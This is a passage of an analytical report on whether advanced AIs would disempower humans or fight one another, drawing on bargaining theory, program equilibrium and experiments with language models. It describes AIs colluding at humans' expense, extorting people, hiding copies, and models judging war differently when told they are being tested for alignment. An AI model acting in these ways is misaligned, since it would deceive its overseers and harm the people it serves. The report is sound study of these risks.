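Barnett also argues that in the long run, when people have lost most of their economic importance, harming them would be easier but there would be less reason to do it. Hunter-gatherers almost never get in the way of anyone's plans today. But if hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments, people who disagreed with them might have a reason to fight them. Humans who lost power peacefully could likewise become too unimportant to attack.

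People harm wild animals that pose no threat, often just by clearing forests. Barnett gives three reasons to think AIs would treat people better than people treat those animals. People can negotiate, trade and make agreements even when their work is worth little. AIs might adopt a norm against harming less capable beings because each could expect to be overtaken by better AIs one day, much as young people support protections for the old. And people might keep up with AIs by enhancing themselves or uploading their minds to computers.

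The first of these reasons helps only if people have something to offer. The second is weaker for an AI that rules unopposed than for one among many, because if it controls which AIs anyone builds, it may never expect to be at the mercy of a stronger one. The third might save some people's place in the world, but only with the ruler's permission.

A commenter put the main objection in terms of bargaining. If AIs don't care about people, they could all gain by agreeing to take everything people own. They might prefer extortion to a damaging war. But over time war would become less risky for them, and people would have less to offer. In the end the AIs might propose that people die painlessly in return for not resisting, which would still be a peaceful settlement that both sides preferred to fighting.

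Barnett answered that even extortion would probably leave people no worse off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would create so much new wealth. He thinks people could still have something like a comfortable retirement, though he acknowledges that he hasn't fully defended this view. The new wealth would make that retirement affordable, but the weaker side can lose what it had even when the total grows, as in the bargain over the 5% share. The history of real hunter-gatherers is also discouraging, since farmers and states took most of their land, usually because they wanted it and not because its inhabitants were a threat.

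Mohseni agrees with Barnett that if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything people have, people would lose nothing when it stopped needing them. The two therefore disagree mostly about whether the AI would want the resources people use.

### How much the AI would have to care

If a fully independent AI does want those resources, and people can't hurt it, every unit it leaves for people is a loss to it. People can keep their old standard of living only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni measures how much it cares with a number between 0 and 1, called c here. The AI weights human welfare by c and its own goal by 1 − c. Its capability, k, is how much of its goal it can achieve with all the resources.

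Suppose that k is 10 and people need a tenth of the resources. If the AI leaves them that tenth, it gives up 1 unit of its own goal and people get a payoff of 0.63. The AI prefers this to keeping everything only if 0.63 × c is more than 1 × (1 − c), so c must be above 0.61. If k is 1,000, the AI gives up 100 units for the same tenth, and c must be above 0.99. If the AI can dictate the terms, c must be higher still, because the AI will stop giving once the next unit of resources is worth more to it than to people.

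| Capability | Least care that could be enough | Care required if the AI dictates terms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

The individual figures mean little because they depend on the units used for human welfare and for the AI's goal, so an AI with a c of 0.9 isn't "90% aligned" in any everyday sense. But in any fixed units, the required care approaches 1 as capability grows.

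Slightly misdirected care would fall further short. An AI might learn to value something measurable, such as reported happiness, instead of welfare itself. If only half of what it valued tracked real welfare, a c of 0.95 would affect the bargain like a c of about 0.90, which would no longer be enough at a capability of 100.

The rise toward 1 depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as the AI becomes more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value people place on that unit. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might fit this description, but one that wanted only a million, and had no use for metal after that, would not.

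The premise can also fail if people's needs shrink as fast as the AI's capability grows. If resources became 1,000 times as productive for people when k reached 1,000, people would need only a thousandth as much, and the care required under the AI's terms would be 0.73, the same as when both numbers were 10. If people needed only a billionth of the resources, the upper end of Paul Christiano's guess described earlier, a c of about three millionths would be enough when k was 1,000. This difference in assumed needs is why Christiano can hope that faint concern would save people while Mohseni asks for nearly perfect care. Mohseni doubts that needs can shrink indefinitely, because technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person requires only so far.

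When he reran his 16,384 combinations with an AI whose goal did not become more valuable as its capability grew, none required a c of 0.9 or more. With insatiable goals, about 42% did. Among the cases where the AI was highly independent, had strong bargaining power and could do people great harm, the median required c was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 without them.

The AI would still need to care about people to some degree if they wanted more than material comfort. Mohseni considers people who also value being able to correct the AI, so much that no amount of wealth would make up for completely losing that ability. The AI has a goal it can fully satisfy, but correction might prevent it from doing so. If people valued control and consumption equally, and full control gave them a 50% chance of correcting the AI, c would have to be at least 0.5 for the AI to accept their control. If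 better oversight raised that chance to 90%, c would have to be at least 0.64. An AI with modest goals might therefore be willing to keep people rich but not to let them overrule it, which would leave them disempowered by this report's definition.

### Which people would do well

An average can hide large differences between people. In one of Mohseni's examples, the richest and best-placed 5% of the population control something the AI depends on, such as the supply of chips. They stay above their old standard of living even if the AI doesn't care about them at all, until its independence reaches about 0.92. For everyone else to do so, the AI's level of care, c, must be 0.81 when its independence is 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. The gap comes from his assumptions that most people would have less bargaining power and would lose more if talks failed.

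Being necessary as a group doesn't help people who can replace one another. If ten towns could all supply the same part, the AI could buy from whichever asked for least. The towns would undercut one another until none got more than it would have without a deal. They would do better by selling through a single organisation, but people outside it would then depend on how its members treated them.

People might try to agree on terms with the AI early, while it still needed them and they could still stop its development. Mohseni thinks an agreement would be most likely to work then, because a later one would reflect the AI's greater power. Even an early agreement would face the commitment problem described above, because it would have to keep binding an AI that might eventually outthink whoever enforced it.

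## Why rival AIs might fight each other

If several AIs became vastly superhuman at about the same time, each would face opponents that could anticipate its plans and damage the computers it ran on. Whether they would be more likely to fight one another than to fight humans depends on what the AIs were like and whether they could agree on how to divide what they wanted.

### What rivalry requires

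The claim that rival AIs might fight each other assumes several AIs of similar power, with conflicting goals, that are free to pursue them and have no one above them to enforce agreements. The argument changes if any of these conditions is missing. An AI far ahead of the others could disable them before they became a threat. AIs whose owners could still switch them off would be more like opposing lawyers than hostile states. If human governments could still punish one AI for attacking another, an AI that feared attack could ask them for protection.

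AIs could fight each other even if they weren't misaligned. An AI that faithfully served the American government and one that faithfully served the Chinese government would be on opposite sides of those governments' disputes.

Today's leading models compete mainly as products. OpenAI and Google want each other's customers, but a model drafting a contract has no evident stake in which company wins them. To become rivals, the models would need goals that lasted beyond a single task and that another AI's success could obstruct. It's also unclear which AIs would count as one side. Millions of copies of a model might act together because they shared a goal, or oppose one another because their owners had given them conflicting instructions.

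### How close the leading developers are

With current data, we can test only the assumption of similar power, and only roughly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median model has stayed on top for about seven weeks.

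Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

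These figures show a close race, but they don't show that the leaders are equally powerful. A model may reach the top only because its rivals' next models aren't out yet. The index would also miss any stronger system that a developer hasn't released. Two AIs with the same score could differ greatly in power if one ran on ten times as many chips.

Rapid self-improvement could also turn a short lead into a decisive one. Suppose AI abilities, on some measure, double every four months. An AI seven weeks ahead of its rival is then about 1.3 times as capable. If AIs took over AI research and the doubling time fell to one week, the same seven-week lead would make it 128 times as capable. The rival might catch up by stealing the leader's software or copying its methods. Otherwise, the two would stay evenly matched only if progress remained slow or both reached a limit.

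In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans gives a reason to expect slower AI progress. He considers an AI that wants only paperclips and could gain power by allowing a more powerful AI to develop. It would face the same problem that humans have with AI, because it might be unable to control the new system, which could take the resources for itself. The paperclip AI might therefore choose not to let the more powerful AI develop.

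His argument is weaker if an AI can improve itself without creating a separate agent, or if it knows how to control what it creates. Competition weakens it further. Suppose an AI can get 60 units of what it wants without building a successor, and has an even chance of getting 100 units or nothing if it builds one. Building would get it 50 units on average, so it holds back. But if a rival is about to build a successor, and holding back would then leave the AI with only 20 units, building becomes the better choice.

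### Secrets and bluffs

Fearon identified causes of war among states that could also lead AIs to fight each other, including disagreement about who would win. For example, if AI A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, AI B thinks A's chance is 40%, and each would lose the equivalent of 10% of the disputed resources by fighting, A will demand at least 60% of the resources and B will offer at most 50%, so no split will satisfy both.

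Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Very capable AIs would make fewer mistakes with the evidence they had, but they might also have more to hide. Unlike a missile silo, a better training method or a flaw that one AI has found in another's software wouldn't show up in satellite photos.

War can also break out when neither side is overconfident. Suppose B is either weak, with a 20% chance of winning a fight, or strong, with a 60% chance. Only B knows which, but A correctly believes there is an 80% chance B is weak. A makes one final demand.

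If A demands half the resources, B accepts whether it is weak or strong, because even a strong B expects only 0.5 from fighting. If A demands 0.9, a weak B still accepts, but a strong B fights, which leaves A with an expected 0.3. With a one-in-five chance that B is strong, A expects 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 from the larger demand, compared with 0.5 from the smaller one, so it does better by risking war. A strong B would like to warn A, but A couldn't rely on the warning because a weak B would give the same one.

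### Upgrades and first strikes

Goldstein expects power to shift between humans and AIs. Such shifts could be even harder to predict between two AIs, because both could be improving and neither might know when the other would next advance.

Frequent changes of lead can make an attack more or less likely. An AI that expects to fall behind in seven weeks has a reason to attack now. But if it also expects to regain the lead later, it has less to fear from falling behind, and a small lead might not be enough to win. The danger is greatest when an AI expects the next change of lead to be the last, as it might if its rival were about to automate its own research.

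An advantage from striking first can make peace unstable even if neither side's power is changing. Suppose two AIs are dividing resources worth 1 in total. Whichever attacks first has a 70% chance of winning everything, and each side loses 0.1 if they fight. Each AI could then expect 0.6 from a surprise attack, so each would need at least 0.6 to be content with peace. Together they would need 1.2, which is more than there is to divide. With the same losses from fighting, a peaceful split is possible only if the first attacker's chance of winning is 60% or less.

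Attacks on computers can be very fast, and the victim might not know who was responsible. But an AI can keep backups in many places, and if an attacker missed some of them, the victim could recover and retaliate. Both sides would be safer if each could see that the other's backups were likely to survive. However, revealing where the backups are would make them easier to destroy.

### Racing to make threats

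AIs might also fight because they made threats too early. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other must swerve to avoid a crash. But if both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, neither can swerve and they crash.

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that AIs could race to make binding commitments if they judged every choice only by its consequences. Such an AI gives in to a believable threat, however unfair, when refusing would lead to a worse outcome. It therefore gains by committing before its rival does. Both would do better if they took time to think and learn about each other, but an AI that waits may find that its rival has already committed.

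In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each rewrite their own code to resist and punish bullies. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war because they define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, and the other to any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are mathematical rules for dividing things.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules can give very similar answers. Suppose A's benefit is proportional to its share of the resources, while B's is the square root of its share, so B gets 71% of the possible benefit from half the resources. Without a deal, neither gets anything. The Nash rule maximizes the product of the two benefits, which gives A 66.7% of the resources. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, which gives A 61.8%. If A has bound itself to fight for 66.7%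 and B has bound itself to concede no more than 61.8%, they will go to war over about 5% of the resources.

One objection is that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes AIs to commit themselves before they have thought everything through. Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. He answers that people can't rewrite their own minds to make a threat binding, and that threats and costly fights do happen among people where nobody keeps order. He says he holds his claims weakly and isn't certain the problem is a big one. A 2025 reply, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed a solution, but its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw and now claims only that the method might stop slightly incompatible commitments from leading to disaster.

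Two AIs could face both a commitment race and a preventive war if threats were easier to make binding than promises. The race requires AIs that can bind themselves to threats, and preventive war happens because the parties can't bind themselves to a promise not to exploit future strength. An AI might only have to change its own code to make a threat binding. The promise would have to bind every later version of the AI, and the rival would have to be able to check that it did.

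### Whether very capable AIs would avoid these traps

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, has studied why AIs might fight each other. Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda for the group, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, covers how AIs might make believable threats and promises and how they might bargain peacefully. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), which Clifton co-wrote, gives conditions under which capable agents would still fight.

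A conflict is costly if some other outcome would have been better for everyone involved. Some researchers argue that agents pursuing their own goals rationally end up in a costly conflict only if they face at least one of three problems. They might have private information that they don't want to reveal, be unable to commit to a peaceful settlement, or fail to coordinate on the same settlement. Greater ability could help with all three, but an AI might still hide its strength, as Japan did in 1904, if revealing it would help its rival.

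The conditions don't cover AIs that value harming or punishing others for its own sake, which Clifton and his co-authors also consider. For example, suppose two evenly matched AIs dispute resources worth 1, and a fight would do 0.1 of damage to each. If each cares only about its own share, both will accept any split that gives each between 0.4 and 0.6. If each also dislikes the other's gains half as much as it likes its own, each needs about 0.47, so the range shrinks to between 0.47 and 0.53.

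The range of deals both AIs would accept shrinks to a single point only when each dislikes the other's gains as much as it likes its own. Mild spite probably wouldn't start a war by itself, but it would make other problems more dangerous. With spite, the two AIs in this example couldn't reach a deal if their estimates of the odds differed by more than about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 points without it. AIs might learn spite from training in games where one side can gain only if the other loses, or they might learn to take revenge because it discourages attacks.

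*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses a broader idea of conflict. It lists three ways in which groups of AIs can go wrong: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. AIs miscoordinate when they fail to work together despite having the same goal, and they are in conflict when different goals prevent them from cooperating. By this definition, two AIs that drained a shared reservoir because neither trusted the other to save water would be in conflict, even if neither attacked the other. Conflict in this sense seems very likely among AIs with different goals, but it is less clear whether it would lead to force or large-scale sabotage.

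### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how current models behave when they play opponents in a crisis. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for different nations, while another model described the consequences of their actions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear action. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models.

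In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Over 21 games and 329 turns, the models chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn they announced an intended action and then chose their actual one, which could be different.

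In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, though only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two, random accidents built into the game escalated an extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing.

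GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint in games without a deadline, and lost all four. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. Two copies of Claude playing each other reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, so their shared training didn't stop them from fighting once they had opposing roles.

The rules may explain part of this aggression. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a concession would usually have lost ground. The models in Payne's power-transition games all reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted, as theories of preventive war predict. But they had been told in the scenario that their opportunity might not come again.

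*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use when models gave advice on a single decision. The researchers asked eight models how far a named country should escalate in various crises. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

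The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Payne's 95% is a share of games and Jensen and colleagues' 2% is a share of answers. Payne's games averaged about 30 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of leading to nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. The remaining difference may come from the setting, since the models in Jensen and colleagues' study weren't trying to win a game.

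The advice was also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked a model each escalation question five times, and it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear threats or attacks more often when they advised North Korea (31% of answers) than when they advised the United States (10%).

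A simpler experiment comes closer to the theory of first strikes. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), AI agents repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing. An agent did best by attacking while the others held back, and worst by holding back while another attacked. They did better if all held back than if all attacked. The game ended as soon as anyone attacked. Four models played a combined 80 games of each version.

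| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown number of rounds | 81.3% |
| Two agents, told that there are 10 rounds | 100% |
| Two agents who can send messages, unknown number of rounds | 42.5% |

Agents that know which round is the last have more reason to attack in it, because they have no future cooperation to protect. If both expect an attack in the last round, they have little reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

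Most of the increase in conflict with three agents may have come from having one more agent that could attack, rather than from each agent becoming more aggressive. If two agents acting independently keep the peace in 35% of games, adding a third, equally restrained agent would lower that to about 21%. The actual figure was about 19%. However, the agents' written reasoning did shift toward striking first.

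### What role-play can show

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the roles and the stakes, so the results can't show whether AIs would develop conflicting goals of their own. They do show that present models can follow the reasoning for a first strike or a preventive war, and often act on it when the game rewards doing so.

Models may also behave differently when they are told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate how willing they would be to start a war, from 0 to 100. For half of the 12,800 ratings, he began the prompt with the sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values." This lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's dropped from 26.8 to almost zero.

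The main influence on the ratings also changed, from the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models without the extra sentence to civilian deaths for 12 of them with it. A peaceful answer in a test is therefore weak evidence of what a model would do elsewhere, though the change doesn't prove that the models were trying to deceive anyone. A violent answer in a game is also weak evidence, since a model might treat the game as fiction.

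Extending these results to a vastly superhuman AI would be even harder. It might find a deal that present models would miss, or have reasons to fight that no researcher thought to include in a prompt.

### What a conflict among AIs might look like

The fighting might begin with a cyberattack. One AI could shut down a rival's cooling systems, corrupt the data it was learning from, or delete its software. It might even alter the rival's goals to make it an ally, without destroying anything useful. If the rival retaliated, the two would be in open conflict, even if people saw only a series of unexplained failures.

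An AI might prefer to seize a rival's computing power rather than destroy it, because captured chips can run more copies of the attacker. Suppose two AIs have 50 data centres each. Destroying 10 of the other's would give one AI a lead of 50 to 40, while capturing them and putting them to work would give it a lead of 60 to 40. Each success would make the next one easier, which would give both sides another reason to strike first.

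An AI could shut a rival out of the economy without attacking it. It could buy most of the world's new chips, sign exclusive contracts with power companies, or persuade customers to stop dealing with the rival. All of this might be legal. But the rival could see that it was losing the ability to compete, and it might use force while it still had a chance of winning.

AIs could also fight through the states and armies they advise. An AI that wanted to destroy a rival's data centres might convince the government it advises that the centres were a military threat. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but as Jensen and colleagues point out, AI could still influence the assessments and options that reach those humans. The people giving the orders might believe they were fighting for their own country's interests.

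But a war between two states wouldn't prove that their AIs were enemies. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs turn their countries against each other while secretly cooperating.

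## How rival AIs might avoid fighting

Very capable AIs might settle disputes better than humans do, because they could have ways of building trust that humans lack. They might be able to read each other's code to help judge whether a promise is sincere, bind themselves to keep their promises, or jointly build a successor that wants what both of them want. Copies of the same model would also start out with a great deal in common.

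### Agreements written in code

Suppose two AIs, A and B, meet once, and each must choose between cooperating and attacking without knowing what the other will choose.

| | B cooperates | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2 each | A −1, B 3 |
| **A attacks** | A 3, B −1 | 0 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma like the earlier one between humans and AIs, so both AIs attack and get nothing, although they could have had 2 each if neither had attacked. The prospect of future trade can't prevent this, because they will never meet again.

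Now suppose each AI hands the decision to a program that can read the other program's code before it acts. Both AIs submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. The two programs match, so both cooperate and each AI gets 2. If A submitted a different program, B's would attack and A would get at most 0. A therefore has no reason to switch, and neither does B.

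The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this arrangement a *program equilibrium* in 2004, though *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) credits three earlier authors with describing the same program. It works because a program is both a set of instructions and text that another program can read, so the programs only have to compare two files rather than predict each other's behaviour.

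Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs that can read each other's code can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone. These outcomes include peace, even on very unequal terms. Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, because an AI facing a program that always attacks can do no better than attack.

### Programs that tolerate differences

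Exact matching is fragile. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one program would make the other attack it, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two AIs from rival companies would be very unlikely to write identical programs unless they had agreed on the text beforehand.

One solution is to check what the other program will do instead of how it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that look for a mathematical proof that their opponent will cooperate. A simple version cooperates if it finds a proof under a set length and attacks if it doesn't. As long as the rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, no opponent can exploit this program, because it cooperates only with opponents that will cooperate with it.

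When the program meets a copy of itself, both cooperate if they search far enough for a proof. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that such a proof exists. If there were a short enough proof of mutual cooperation, both copies would find it and cooperate, so the conclusion would be true. The proof system can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement, which here is that both copies cooperate.

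Small differences in a program's default can still matter. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when this cautious program meets its mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will attack. Because they are mirror images, they must act in opposite ways. The cautious program never cooperates with an attacker, so it must be the one that attacks, and the trusting program cooperates and gets −1. This happens even though each can read the other's code perfectly and would cooperate with an opponent that always cooperated.

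Simulation is another way to tolerate differences between programs. If two programs each ran the other to see what it would do, every simulation would start another, and neither program would finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. He compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

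If the small probability is 5%, two such programs run an average of 20 nested simulations before one of them cooperates outright. Every program above it then copies that choice, so both sides cooperate. An opponent that always attacked would meet cooperation 5% of the time and average 0.15, far less than the 2 it could get by cooperating.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that some programs of this kind can cooperate with each other even if they work in different ways. Adding a third player causes a problem because, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains, each simulation would then have to simulate two opponents. With the same 5% chance of stopping, each simulation would start 1.9 new ones on average, and the tenth generation alone would contain about 600. A world with many powerful AIs would need a better method.

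### Secrets and hasty threats

All these programs are designed for cases where each side knows what is at stake and how strong the other is. An AI with a secret weapon might still refuse to reveal it, for the reasons Japan had in 1904. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) propose programs that reveal private information only if the other side's program meets certain conditions. They prove that, under some assumptions, such programs need no mediator to reach agreements that waste nothing.

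The earlier example, in which B was either weak or strong, shows how this could help. A did best by demanding 90% of the resources and accepting a one-in-five risk of war, which gave it 0.78 on average. A strong B fought and expected 0.5. Suppose B's program instead offers to prove that B is strong, but only to a program that will then give B 0.55. A would still get 0.9 from a weak B and would now get 0.45 from a strong one, or 0.81 on average. Both A and a strong B would gain, and there would be no war.

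This works only if B can prove its strength, because a weak B would also want to claim the 0.55. A's program must also be unable to pass on what it learns, and B must be able to check this. Otherwise, if B proved its strength by revealing a flaw in A's software, A could fix the flaw and then break the deal.

Code could also help with commitment races. *Boomerang* proposes a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding. When the delay ends, each AI confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that choice depend on the others' choices. With this delay, the two AIs that went to war over about 5% of the resources could have noticed the clash and backed down. But an AI can follow this procedure only if it hasn't already made an irreversible threat, and it would want to know that its rival hadn't made one either.

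### Building a joint successor

Two AIs could also stop being rivals by merging. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compares them to two companies that could trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and act without knowing everything about each other. A merger removes some of these problems but makes the company harder to manage, because employees have aims of their own. Dai suggests that AIs might find merging much more attractive than companies do. They could create a third AI that pursued a combination of their goals and hand everything over to it.

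Suppose two AIs, A and B, control 60 and 40 units of resources, and each spends 15% of its share on defending itself against the other. They have 51 and 34 units left for their goals. If they instead built a joint successor to replace them, it would have no rival to defend against and could devote 60 units to A's goal and 40 to B's, so both would gain.

Merging could also remove the main cause of preventive war. No separate rival would remain to grow stronger, and the successor would not want to break the deal because the deal would be part of its goals.

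The way the AIs combine their goals would strongly affect what each one gets. One method is to weight each goal by its owner's power, here 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and build a successor that maximizes the weighted total. If both goals benefit equally from every extra unit of resources, the successor will give all 100 units to A's goal, because each unit counts for 0.6 there and only 0.4 for B's. B would never agree to that. The same weights produce a 60–40 split if each doubling of resources is worth the same to a goal, however much it already has. Otherwise, to get that split, the AIs would have to write it into the successor's goal.

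The two AIs would also have to merge into a single successor without either cheating. They could build the successor at a site both could watch and transfer their resources to it in small steps. If each step moved 1% of what they owned, an AI that broke off early would gain very little. The last step would be the hardest, because each AI would have to shut down without being sure that the other had no hidden copy.

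Both AIs would also need to know how to build a successor that really had the goal they agreed on. Human developers face the same problem now, and it makes the paperclip AI in Gans's argument reluctant to build anything more powerful than itself. Two AIs that couldn't solve it might prefer to stay separate and trade.

### Copies of one model

Copies of the same model might have less need for these mechanisms. If they had the same goals, they would not need to divide anything between them. Even if they had different tasks, each could predict the other's reasoning by examining its own. An AI facing an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma might conclude that the copy would make the same choice it did. It would then be choosing between cooperating, which gives them 2 each, and defecting, which gives them 0 each.

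Two copies of the same AI might cooperate because each expects the other to make the same choice. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a good reason to cooperate, since one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* studies the more realistic case of agents that are alike but not identical. Its players learn how similar they are before they choose, and can cooperate if they are similar enough.

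A shared origin would do less to prevent fighting once copies had different instructions, as with the two copies of Claude that fought each other in Payne's simulated crises. Two copies that both follow the rule "attack when it helps my side" would reason the same way but have opposite aims if they were on opposing sides.

### How well AIs could inspect each other

The programs in these theories are short and readable, while today's AI models consist of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. The forum post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AIs reading each other's code to humans trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. It also expresses doubt that AIs will have explicit goals that they could write down and combine. Present research offers little help with these problems. In 2022, *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* identified only one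 published attempt to apply machine learning to program equilibrium, and that attempt fixed most of each program's structure in advance.

A vastly superhuman AI might understand such models much better than humans do. It could also avoid the problem by writing a simple program to carry out one agreement and giving that program control of whatever the agreement covered. Two AIs that never understood each other's minds might still be able to read 1,000 lines of code that controlled a shared power station.

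They might not need perfect understanding either. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program that played the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs in the table above. Each program received partial information about its opponent. The researchers varied how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity this information removed, from none to all, and how cautious the programs were. A program with a caution level of 0.8, for example, cooperates only if it thinks its opponent is at least 80% likely to be one it would choose to cooperate with. Programs that earned more than average became more common over time.

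Cooperation appeared suddenly as uncertainty fell. At a caution level of 0.8, every population ended in mutual attack when information about how the programs behave removed 47% of the uncertainty, but in full cooperation when it removed 48%. At a caution level of 0.5, removing 14% was enough. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when they could identify their opponent exactly.

These numbers describe eight simple programs, and Duclaux and colleagues say much work remains before the theory applies to large AI models. The single sharp threshold also depends on an unproven assumption about the length of certain mathematical proofs. Under the opposite assumption, the programs still cooperate fully when they know a lot about each other, but the change is less clear-cut.

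### Showing one program and running another

Reading a rival's program is useful only if that program is the one that will run. An AI could publish a peaceful program and connect its weapons to a different one. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to its opponent, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, where neither player can read the other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is that both sides attack.

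Testing the other AI wouldn't necessarily solve this, because an AI capable of proving its honesty might also be able to fake the proof. If A could tell B's tests from a real confrontation, it could behave well in every test and attack only when the confrontation was real. Chupilkin found that present models already rate war differently when told in a prompt that they are being tested.

Two AIs could also try to control the hardware by jointly building the computers that run the agreement and each placing its own sensors there. This could work at known sites, but an AI can also run at sites its rival doesn't know about. Suppose A has ten secret data centres and B has an independent 80% chance of finding each one. B will almost certainly find at least one and learn that A is cheating. But there's about an 89% chance that at least one stays hidden, and a single site might be enough for a copy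 of A to survive a war.

An AI that can copy itself across the world might more easily break its promises and escape the consequences than human criminals, whose bodies make them easier to find and punish. But human arms agreements are imperfect too. AIs wouldn't need to rule out every hidden copy, as long as any that remained were too weak to make cheating worthwhile.

### Agreeing on what is fair

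Even if the AIs could inspect each other perfectly, they would still have to decide what to agree on. In the earlier dispute over 100 data centres, programs that read each other could enforce a 59–41 split as easily as an equal one.

Suppose A and B each submit a program that accepts only a split giving its own side 55. Their demands add up to 110, so they go to war, even though each can read the other's program and see the war coming. Each then expects 40 instead of the 50 it could have had. They could add a rule that splits the difference whenever their demands clash, but then each would have a reason to exaggerate its demand.

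Rival AIs might find it easier than humans do to settle disputes. They could compare many possible settlements quickly, and they wouldn't need to please voters. But better reasoning doesn't by itself identify one fair division, since the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining rules both follow from reasonable-sounding principles and can give different answers. The strongest argument for peace between superintelligences is that they could enforce almost any deal they reached, and the claim that they would always reach a deal is weaker.

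### Whether humans would be part of the deal

If these methods worked, they might work only for AIs. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if twenty superintelligences could all do better by cooperating, people should expect them to find a way to do it. He thinks such agreements would leave humans out. People can't read an AI's code well enough to trust it, and they have no code of their own to offer in return. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs make such a deal at humans' expense.

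Dai draws a similar conclusion in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai replies that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace with each other, let alone the laws that protected human property.

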